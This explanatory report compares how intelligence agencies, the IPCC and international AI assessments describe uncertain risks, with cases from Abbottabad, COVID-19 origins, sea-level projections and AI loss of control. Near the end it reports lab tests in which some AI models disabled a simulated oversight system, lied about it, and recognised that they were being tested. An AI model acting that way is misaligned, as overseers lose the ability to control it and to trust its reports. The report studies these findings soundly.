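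The tables work badly for small risks. The sceptics' median of 0.12% for an AI catastrophe is below the bottom of the American scale, so an analyst would probably call it "almost no chance". The concerned group's 20% falls on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Described in these words, the two groups would seem to nearly agree. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a reader who knows only a range should act on its midpoint. The midpoint of "almost no chance" is 3%, or 25 times the sceptics' estimate. A minister who followed this rule would therefore approve a measure that is justified only if the risk is above 1%, even though the sceptics' actual estimate is far below that threshold.

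Friedman and Zeckhauser also complained that "remote" could mean one in ten or one in a million. Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War* reports that Friedman described the guidelines as "sort of using numbers, sort of not". For AI catastrophe, an agency could remove much of this ambiguity by adding terms for one in a thousand and one in a million, or by printing the number.

### The compound in Abbottabad

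In spring 2011 American intelligence agencies suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Operatives had followed a man they believed to be his former courier to the compound, but it could also have belonged to a drug dealer or another terrorist. According to the accounts that Friedman and Zeckhauser draw on, President Obama's advisers disagreed at a meeting in March about how likely it was that bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA team hunting him gave a probability as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%, most people said about 80%, and some said 40% or even 30%. Obama complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and reportedly concluded that the odds were about even.

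Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's advisers should have given him one figure. If he found estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% equally believable, he should have acted on their average, 69%, because any lower figure would give the low estimates extra weight without a reason.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would go further and weight the estimates by credibility. The team leader may have been too attached to his own work. Morell, who had been through the debate over Iraq's weapons, was wary of drawing conclusions from partial information. He said that everyone had seen the same intelligence and that past experience explained the differences. The lowest estimate, 40%, came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, so it deserved less weight. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts should do this weighting themselves, since a president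 may hardly know the people briefing him.

They also warn against building caution into a probability. A cautious analyst tends to understate the chance that bin Laden is in the compound and overstate the chance of a terrorist attack, because each makes disappointment less likely. An AI adviser may likewise overstate p(doom) to be on the safe side. If the minister then adds her own safety margin, she counts the same caution twice.

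Obama may not have made the mistake they describe. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay disputes that "50/50" was an estimate at all, and reads Obama's comments as meaning that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. On that reading, telling him "69%" would not have removed his ignorance. In a 2014 interview with WUSF, Friedman called for a weighted average with a clear statement of confidence, which would have answered at least part of Obama's complaint.

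Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. If Obama really believed the odds were even, his threshold for acting can't have been above 50%, so an estimate of 69% would probably have led to the same order. A single figure might have helped him more in deciding whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three hypothetical briefings that all put the chance at 70%. In one, analysts have run out of ways to learn more, and another month will at most move the estimate to 60% or 80%. In another, there is a 50% chance that a month's work will settle whether bin Laden is there. A president has much more reason to wait in the second case, provided that bin Laden is unlikely to notice the surveillance and leave.

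Their advice is harder to follow for AI. The choice of pooling rule made little difference in 2011, when the four estimates had an average of 69% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 75%. For the invented panel on AI risk, the average was 10.5% and the geometric mean of odds gave 2.3%. Advisers who reduced the AI debate to a single figure would be making much of the decision themselves when they chose the rule.

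### COVID-19: a disagreement left open

American intelligence agencies have disagreed since 2021 about how the COVID-19 pandemic began, and they have published their differing views without merging them into one. The table shows the last full tally, from June 2023, updated with the CIA's change of position in January 2025.

| Agency | Most likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Natural infection from an animal | Low |
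| FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| Energy Department | Laboratory incident | Low |
| CIA | Laboratory or other research | Low |
| One other agency | Undecided | None given |

This is more honest than a compromise would have been, because a reader can see that nearly every agency has low confidence and that counting agencies will not settle the question. But the agencies mostly said which origin they thought more likely without saying by how much. Two agencies that put the probability of a given origin at 51% and 49% would appear on opposite sides, as would two at 90% and 10%, so a minister could not tell a near-tie from a deep dispute. She could still support safer laboratories and tighter control of the wildlife trade, since each would reduce the risk of another pandemic whichever agencies are right about this one.

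A document released in June 2026 shows how easily a careful statement can change when others report it. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* describes a May 2020 assessment by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its analysts placed "equal weight" on the accidental escape of a laboratory-modified virus, the accidental escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and natural emergence. If equal weight means equal probability, they saw a two in three chance that a laboratory was involved. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files*, citing ODNI, reported equal weight for laboratory and natural theories, which sounds like a one in two chance. Reports on AI risk could differ in the same way if one panel counted misuse and loss of control as separate explanations and another combined them.

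Political leaders have claimed far more than the agencies agree on. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the pandemic's true origin. ODNI is the office responsible for Directive 203 and its rule against slanting analysis. In June 2026, ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) called research in Wuhan "now widely viewed as the source" of a leak that started the pandemic, and its *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* accused career intelligence leaders of suppressing the truth. But the agencies issued no new consensus with the documents, as South Asian Herald's *Gabbard releases declassified COVID origin files reigniting lab leak debate* reported.

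James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on ODNI's investigation, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that between 2021 and 2023 CIA analysts had repeatedly found a laboratory leak likely, and that managers had altered or buried their findings. He acknowledged that he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up, and a CIA spokesperson called his testimony "dishonest political theater", according to U.S. Right to Know. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that in November a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's claim that it could not release more of the records, saying that the reports remained readable after redaction. If Erdman is right, the published split understated how many analysts favoured a leak. Outsiders can't check this without the documents, so they have to trust the people who decide what goes into the record of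 dissent.

### Do numbers work better than words?

Kent's colleagues objected that numbers would add only false precision. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this objection using 888,328 forecasts about world politics, given as percentages in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence. The researchers rounded the forecasts to match sets of verbal terms, including the ones American analysts use, and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most, which suggests that the difference was usually meaningful when they said 65% instead of 70%. The loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons.

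Such losses arise because, if the true chance of an event is p and a reader takes it to be q, the expected squared error rises by (p − q)². Suppose an analyst correctly puts a risk at 22% but writes "unlikely", and the reader takes that to mean 32.5%, the midpoint of the term's range. The error rises by 0.011. If the reader takes the sceptics' 0.12% to be 3%, it rises by only 0.0008. The study is therefore good evidence for using numbers on ordinary political questions, but it probably understates the harm of using words for rare catastrophes.

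*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* reports experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action and more open to gathering further information. This counts against the common fear that numbers will make leaders reckless. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task. An agency that wants numbers from its analysts should therefore train them and check their results.

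Professionals can also use information about confidence if someone spells it out. In another experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the scope for learning more each had a distinct effect on how national security professionals judged a risky decision. Readers can't learn any of these three things from a bare "low confidence", as in the COVID-19 tally.

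The Iraq estimate was a disastrous failure, but a single case is weak evidence of how accurate analysts usually are. Other evidence on their calibration is more encouraging. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, as events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered most for policy, perhaps because mistakes there would have had worse consequences for them. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards removed much of the bias.

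### Questions that events may never answer

The Canadian study was possible only because the outcomes of the analysts' forecasts became known. Obama learned who was in the compound within hours of the raid, and inspectors settled the question of Iraq's weapons within about two years. An agency can use such outcomes to discover that events it calls "likely" happen 85% of the time, and adjust its forecasts. An adviser who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5% can't learn whether that estimate is accurate in time to use the correction. Even if no catastrophe happens by 2100, that will barely help to show whether 5% or 0.12% was the better estimate.

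The two cases also differ in what the experts are estimating. Someone in Abbottabad knew whether bin Laden was there, so better spying could have uncovered the answer. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe depends partly on systems that nobody has built and choices that nobody has made. Kent discussed a similar question, whether a foreign country would lengthen a runway when its leaders might not have decided yet. He thought an analyst could only reason from the logic of the situation.

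The COVID-19 split is therefore the closest of these cases to the dispute over AI. Almost seven years after the outbreak, the agencies still have no agreed answer, and nobody can say which of them judged the evidence best. A government's AI advisers could still put each dissent next to the judgement it disputes and say which evidence the dissenters reject, as the Energy Department's experts did with the tubes, because that doesn't require a track record. But they would have no equivalent of the Canadian data, so they couldn't check whether their estimates were systematically too high or too low.

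## How the IPCC grades its findings and builds its scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also has to describe events that nobody can check for decades. Two United Nations bodies set it up in 1988, and it now has 195 member countries. Its main duty is to review the literature on climate change, which it does through three working groups (Herrando-Pérez 2019). The groups use a shared scale to grade how certain their findings are, but the emissions scenarios behind many of their projections are not assigned probabilities.

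### Confidence first, then likelihood

The IPCC's three working groups once graded their findings differently. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), the group on physical science mostly used likelihood, while the group on impacts mixed likelihood with confidence. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all three groups a common procedure.

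IPCC authors begin by rating the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way. The authors then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same pair of ratings. If the evidence is limited and the agreement low, the authors report those two ratings without a confidence level.

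Authors can add a likelihood if they have a quantitative basis for it, such as statistics, model results or a formal survey of experts. They normally also need high or very high confidence, so if "likely" appears without a confidence level, readers can assume that confidence is at least high.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
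| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is "likely" as well as "very likely". On the American intelligence scale, "likely" stops at 80%. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give an exact range, such as 90–95%, when they know enough. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

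Under these rules, an entry on human extinction from AI would be short. The two groups in the 2023 experiment gave medians of 0.12% and 20%, about 170 times apart, so the authors could not agree even on an order of magnitude. They would probably have to write "limited evidence, low agreement", explain what each side relies on, and leave out the likelihood. Adding one could easily hide the dispute, as it would with the American intelligence terms, under which both medians count as "unlikely".

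Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. That would have exposed the spread of estimates on Kent's board in 1951 before its members agreed on the phrase "serious possibility". Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to publish a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to the grade, and to give information about unlikely outcomes that would do great harm.

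*Confident, likely, or both?* mentions criticism that IPCC authors applied the guidance inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report, and that the differences between its scales are still unclear. The panel nevertheless kept the guidance unchanged for the Sixth.

### How the range for climate sensitivity narrowed

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a committee of American scientists put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC's Fifth Report gave the same range 34 years later, but its Sixth Report cut the width of the range in half.

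| | Fifth Report (2013) | Sixth Report (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | None | 3°C |
| Likely range | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5–4°C |
| Outer limits | Extremely unlikely below 1°C, very unlikely above 6°C | Very likely 2–5°C |

In 2013, estimates of climate sensitivity based on the warming measured since the nineteenth century tended to be lower than those from climate models. Because of this disagreement, the Fifth Report lowered the bottom of the likely range, which had been 2°C in the Fourth Report, and gave no best estimate.

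By 2021 researchers better understood how clouds respond to warming and had better reconstructions of past climates, such as the last ice age. They had also found that the uneven pattern of recent warming had probably made climate sensitivity look lower than it will be in the long run. The IPCC's 2021 report combined these lines of evidence and did not rely directly on the newest climate models, some of which put sensitivity above 5°C.

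Several weak pieces of evidence can give a strong result if they are independent. In an invented example, 3°C and 5°C of warming start out equally likely. Three lines of evidence, from clouds, the recent temperature record and past climates, each favour 3°C by three to one. Any one alone would leave 5°C with a 25% chance, but together they favour 3°C by 27 to one, which leaves 5°C with a chance of less than 4%. This is the multiplication rule from the discussion of pooling, and it suits separate physical measurements well.

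The Sixth Report assigns high confidence to the new range's lower limit of 2°C but only medium confidence to its upper limit of 5°C. A government worried about the worst case therefore learned less from the report than the narrower range suggests.

### What readers make of the words

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises an experiment on how the public understands the likelihood terms. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave the probability they thought the authors meant, along with a lowest and a highest value. Participants were randomly assigned to see either the sentences as printed, with the IPCC's table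 of definitions, or a version with the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the authors had intended. The vast majority took "very likely" in one sentence to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. That implies a 30% chance that the event will not happen, at least three times what the authors meant.

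Verma, Howgego and Padma report that printing the numbers helped, with 40% of the second group understanding the terms as the IPCC defines them, compared with 27% of the first. The gain was largest for the most extreme terms, and answers also became more similar across languages. Most people still misunderstood the terms even with the ranges printed in front of them. Budescu suspected that some of them had let their own opinions about the climate affect their answers.

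The panel could also change its definitions to match how people already use the words. Budescu and his colleagues derived new ranges from American participants' answers and tested them on the Australian and British samples. About 40% of those answers fitted the new ranges, while 26% fitted the panel's. Budescu recommends doing both, with ranges that no longer overlap. "Likely" might then mean 60% to 85%, and authors could print a narrower range when they had good evidence for it.

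IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change anything. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, told Verma and colleagues that the panel would do well to consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change, saying that officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. He may be right about officials, who work with the reports for years, but the experiment tested members of the public, who usually see the terms in news stories without the table.

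Words for small probabilities cause another misunderstanding, which matters more for AI. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British participants read forecasts containing either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Both phrases suggested a chance of roughly 20%, but 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". Participants also looked at a chart of sea-level projections and chose a value to complete the forecast. In the "unlikely" group, 60% chose a value that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% in the "small possibility" group.

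A panel that agreed on a 10% risk from AI and called it "unlikely" could therefore lead readers to think that its members were divided, or that the danger was a fringe idea. Giving a number would avoid much of this. In a later experiment, Juanchich and colleagues found that, compared with people who read "unlikely", those who read "10–33%" thought more scientists agreed. The wording made no difference to how concerned people were.

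### Ice sheets and the low-confidence projection

Scientists disagree far more about Antarctica than about climate sensitivity. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms in a Simple Antarctic Ice Sheet* lists estimates of how much the continent's melting ice will add to sea level by 2100. The central estimates range from 2.4 centimetres to more than a metre, a factor of about 40. The largest come from a model in which tall coastal ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, a process that may or may not happen on a large scale.

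Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used Cooke's classical model to turn this disagreement into probabilities. At two-day workshops in the United States and Britain in 2018, 22 specialists estimated snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. Their estimates covered four dates and two scenarios, with warming of 2°C or 5°C by 2100.

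Each expert also answered 16 test questions about ice sheets. The study's supplement, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues), shows that most of them did badly. The best calibration score was 0.52, and the worst was about one in 70 million. Only eight experts scored well enough to receive any weight, and two of them received 58% of the total.

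The weights made little difference to this forecast, even though it depends so heavily on two people. With 5°C of warming, it gave a 5% chance that the ice sheets would add more than 170 centimetres by 2100. Weighting the same eight experts equally would have raised that threshold to 179 centimetres. Both figures leave out a small allowance for melting at the rate of 2000–2010. The weights mattered more for the invented AI panel in the section on pooling, where giving one expert half of the total weight doubled the answer.

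The experts also judged whether the ice sheets would tend to lose ice together. If the three ice sheets were independent, the chance that all of them exceed their own 5% worst cases would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If they always moved together, it would be one in 20. For 2300, with 5°C of warming, the total rise with a 5% chance of being exceeded is 8.2 metres if the ice sheets are independent and 12.1 metres if they always move together. It is 9.7 metres based on the experts' answers.

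| Ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100 | Median | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Report, highest emissions pathway | 19 cm | 6–35 cm |
| 2018 experts, 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 22–112 cm |

The two rows assume slightly different amounts of warming. After adjusting for that, Bamber and colleagues put the top of the likely range at 94 centimetres, almost three times the Fifth Report's figure. When they added glaciers and the expansion of seawater as it warms, they found a 5% chance that total sea-level rise would exceed two metres. The experts were also less certain than a similar group had been before the Fifth Report, because researchers had since discovered new ways for ice to collapse. Waiting for more research can therefore leave a government with a wider range of estimates.

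The elicitation also revealed a weakness in how the panel had reported sea level. A "likely" range can leave up to a third of the probability outside it, and people who build sea defences care most about the chance of a rise above that range. Willy Aspinall, who co-wrote the study, said in a University of Bristol statement that looking only at the likely range, as the Fifth Report did, "may be misleading".

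The Sixth Report left the disputed processes out of its main projection of sea-level rise and included them in a second one. Under the highest emissions pathway, the main projection had a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, using only processes rated at least medium confidence. The second projection drew on the 2018 elicitation and the ice-cliff model, and was marked as low confidence. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the top of the second projection's equivalent range as 1.61 metres. The Sixth Report added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out.

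Planners can choose between these figures according to what they are building. The main projection is enough for a beach path that the council can move in 20 years, but the designers of a power station that must stay dry for a century should look at the second. Neither project has to wait for glaciologists to agree about ice cliffs, and an average of the two projections would be a poor guide for both.

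The panel described the second projection as "low-likelihood, high-impact". "Low-likelihood" is hard to defend when the panel has low confidence in its understanding of the processes involved. *A Flood Damage Allowance Framework for Coastal Protection With Deep Uncertainty* points out that researchers have no agreed range of outcomes or likelihoods for Antarctic melting. "Unknown likelihood" would have been more accurate. Anyone writing a report on AI in the same format would also be tempted to call the disputed outcome improbable.

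### Should scenarios have probabilities?

How much the world warms also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit. The panel published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 and declined to say which were more likely. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that governments have to know how likely warming is before they can decide how to combat it. If the specialists gave no probabilities, he wrote, users who knew less about the subject would supply their own.

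Two of the scenario authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Scientists can get probabilities from repeated measurements of nature, but this century will happen only once, and its emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made. Narayanan and Kapoor later objected to estimates of extinction from AI on similar grounds.

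The number of IPCC scenarios that reach a given level of warming has nothing to do with how likely that warming is, but an official might still work out her own odds by treating every scenario as equally likely. Two of the five main pathways in the Sixth Assessment Report lead to a central estimate of more than 3.5°C of warming by 2100, so she would give such a pathway a 40% chance. None of the seven pathways that replaced them in 2026 goes that high, so her figure would fall to zero. She would also give a 43% chance to a pathway with less than 2°C of warming, because three of the seven stay below that level. The designers included those three to study the goals of the Paris climate agreement.

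Many users made a different mistake and treated the highest pathway, RCP8.5, as the expected one. Published in 2011, RCP8.5 assumed a century of heavy coal use and was meant to show the upper end of what might happen without climate policy. Many scientists nevertheless came to call it "business as usual". In the ice-sheet study, for example, Bamber and colleagues noted that their 5°C future was roughly comparable to RCP8.5 and described that future as "closer to business as usual".

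The mistake matters only for some uses. An engineer can reasonably test whether a sea wall would hold under RCP8.5. But an economist who treats the damage under RCP8.5 as the expected cost of doing nothing will overstate the benefits of cutting emissions. In terms of the threshold formula, she has given a worst-case loss a probability close to one.

### The highest pathway after 2026

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the new scenarios that an international group of researchers has designed for the IPCC's next report. The researchers judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted some climate policies, and recent emissions have been lower than the pathway assumed. The new top scenario, "High",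 has emissions as high as the researchers consider plausible, in a world where governments repeal climate policies.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the top pathway of each generation through the same simple climate model.

| Highest pathway | IPCC report | Warming by 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | Fourth | 4.6°C (3.5–6.1°C) |
| RCP8.5 | Fifth | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5°C) |
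| SSP5-8.5 | Sixth | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2°C) |
| High | Seventh, in preparation | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |

The new top pathway has about half the total carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 between 2024 and 2100. Part of the drop reflects real progress, and part corrects the old misreading. A scenario that continues today's policies is about 1.7°C cooler in 2100 than SSP5-8.5. Hausfather attributes around 0.7°C of that difference to success in reducing emissions, and the remaining 1°C to SSP5-8.5 never having been a likely future. Nobody can measure this split directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the policies and cheap solar panels.

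Scientists had expected the change, and Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* called the idea "neither new nor controversial" among them. The political reaction was much stronger. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) reports that President Trump wrote that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* claimed that the pathway had misinformed many costly regulations. Roger Pielke Jr., a longtime critic of RCP8.5, wrote in *The Retreat Continues* (2026) that the scenario designers had also found SSP3-7.0, the second-highest pathway, implausible.

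Trump's version is mistaken because RCP8.5 described what would follow from certain assumptions, and nobody had forecast that those assumptions would come true. Pielke's version is closer to the evidence. Van Vuuren and colleagues call only the emissions of SSP5-8.5 "implausible". But they designed their "High" scenario to be as high as plausible, and its total emissions are about a quarter below those of SSP3-7.0, so Pielke's conclusion is a fair inference. Settling the charge about regulations requires checking, case by case, whether an agency used the pathway as a stress test or as its expected future.

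Extreme warming is still possible under the lower top pathway. The range for "High" reaches 4.4°C because climate sensitivity is still uncertain, and WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100. The low end has also moved. Even the most ambitious new pathway passes 1.5°C, the lower of the Paris goals, before returning close to it by 2100.

The new scenarios still have no numerical probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that any figures would depend on subjective judgements that researchers in the field do not widely share. However, they do make rough judgements of likelihood. They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible" likelihood, and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest pathways less likely than those in between. This is a sensible compromise, since readers who know that the top pathway is at the edge of what experts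 consider plausible are less likely to plan for it as the normal case.

Users may next misread the new "Medium" pathway, which continues current policies and leads to 2.9°C. According to Hausfather, its designers warn that it "should not be considered" the most likely scenario. But many users will probably take it as the forecast because it sits in the middle, has a reassuring name and comes with no competing estimate. The British government and the OECD also had to choose whether to assign probabilities to their AI scenarios.

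### The literature and the governments behind the grades

The grading system works best when there is a large body of research to assess. The Sixth Report's volume on physical science cites more than 14,000 publications. The IPCC could narrow the range for climate sensitivity because separate research fields had studied it for decades. It could judge agreement by comparing studies, which is more informative than counting opinions. Review is slow. The IPCC (2026) invited experts from around the world to comment on the first draft of the next physical science volume between August and October, and further rounds will follow.

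Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists check that each sentence matches the underlying chapters. A government that has accepted a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few academics. But approval also gives every government a chance to weaken the text. Science|Business' *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action* describes how, in the outlines of the next reports, a long heading about moving from fossil fuels to electricity and clean energy became "Energy transitions".

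The AI assessments modelled on the IPCC do not have the same kind of literature or approval process. Their writers could still record their own estimates before they meet, publish a traceable account of each judgement, print numerical probabilities beside terms such as "likely", and keep disputed outcomes in a separate low-confidence projection. Confidence levels would be harder to copy. If most studies of a danger test AI models that companies have since replaced, a finding of "high agreement" among those studies may apply only to the older models.

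## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel

Two international assessments of AI borrow from the IPCC. In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a shared scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and the International AI Safety Report has appeared in three editions. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up a standing scientific panel on AI, which published its first report in July 2026 with Bengio as one of its two chairs. Both groups have to describe expert disagreements without settling them, and both have committed not to tell governments what to do.

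### Who controls the wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first two editions. The government said these rules drew on the practice of bodies such as the IPCC. Each country at the summit nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, and the UN, the European Union and the OECD also nominate members. The panel comments on drafts, but the chair appoints the writers and has the final say over scope and wording. The writers must acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement" among experts, and may not make policy recommendations. Panel members who still object to a near-final draft can ask to have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

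Governments don't approve the International AI Safety Report line by line, as they do at the IPCC, so they can't delay it over the wording of a sentence. Bengio published an interim edition only six months after the summit. But every edition has a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of the governments that supported it, so a minister can disown a finding more easily than if her officials had approved it.

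The United States may have stopped taking part in the International AI Safety Report. An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the first two editions, but the countries named in the 2026 edition do not include the United States.

### Loss of control in three editions

The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published the third edition in February 2026. All three editions have a section on "loss of control", which deals with AI systems that people could no longer restrain.

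| Edition | Experts' views of the likelihood | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Implausible, likely, or a "low-likelihood" risk that deserves consideration because of its severity | Whether capable enough AI agents will arrive in the medium term, and whether safeguards will be ready in time |
| January 2025 | Implausible, likely, or a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because of its severity | Whether AI will gain the abilities needed to undermine control, and whether it would use them |
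| February 2026 | Implausible, or likely enough to deserve attention because of its severity | "future AI capabilities, behavioural propensities, and deployment trajectories" |

Neither these summaries nor the rest of the 2026 section gives a probability. Bengio explained in the interim edition that researchers had no agreed method for judging how likely loss of control is. He added that expert opinion could offer some guidance but could not replace research.

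Nobody defined "low-likelihood" or "modest-likelihood" in the middle column with numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the change in 2025 meant that experts had become more worried. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment, whose median was 0.12%, could belong to the "implausible" camp or the "low-likelihood" one. By 2026 the more worried camp could include anyone from a sceptic who found a 1% risk alarming to Yampolskiy, who put it at 99%.

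The definition of loss of control also changed between editions. In 2024 it meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they were clearly causing harm. Bengio pointed out that this need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The 2026 section concentrates on severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and leaves out most of the ways people might gradually hand over decisions to machines. An expert could consistently call the 2024 event likely and the 2026 event unlikely, so the disappearance of the "likely" camp does not show that anyone changed their mind.

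By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had divided the question of whether humans could lose control of AI into three conditions. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Suppose a sceptic gives the first condition a 60% chance, the second a 5% chance if the first holds, and the third a 4% chance if both do. The combined probability is 0.12%. A worried expert who answers 80%, 50% and 50% gets 20%. The example is invented, but its totals match the two medians from the 2023 experiment, which concerned a different event. It shows that two people's estimates can differ by a factor of about 170 even if they nearly agree about how capable AI will become. Bengio and colleagues could have asked their advisers for these three probabilities and published the range of answers.

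A government can also influence the third condition. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a deployment that affect the danger: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach (such as the internet or cloud computers), and what it has permission to do. A regulator could limit an AI system's permissions in a power grid without deciding which camp is right about its intentions.

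The 2025 edition had linked the risk of losing control of AI to the speed of progress. Bengio wrote that if progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that AI will gain the necessary abilities within several years, but otherwise this is unlikely. Ministers can therefore monitor the speed of progress to help judge the risk. Part of the dispute about loss of control also depends on a dispute about timing, and forecasters have a track record on timing that others can check.

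### Evidence that ages quickly

The 2026 edition has much more experimental evidence than the first. In one laboratory test, researchers gave AI models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Others recognised that they were taking a test, which makes reassuring results harder to trust. But Bengio and colleagues also report that models that behaved like this usually failed in basic ways or were easy to catch, and that agents could not yet work alone for long periods.

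The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2026 the UN panel put the doubling time at four to seven months and expected agents to soon handle tasks that take a person days or weeks if that pace continued. It also described an AI model that had found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that human reviewers had missed for 27 years.

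An annual report can't keep up with changes like these. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October, was the first of the updates between editions, and the UN panel plans short briefs on particular subjects. Updates help most with facts about what AI can do and less with the disagreement over loss of control, because the 2023 experiment found that even the most informative early results would barely move the two sides' views closer.

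### The UN panel's preliminary report

The General Assembly asked its panel to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, and excluded military uses of AI from the panel's work. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. They include two each from the United States and China. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

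In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning that the agreement is not unanimous. No member has to endorse every point, but the report does not identify the points in dispute or the members who objected. By contrast, readers of the 2002 estimate on Iraq could find out that the State Department rejected its nuclear judgement.

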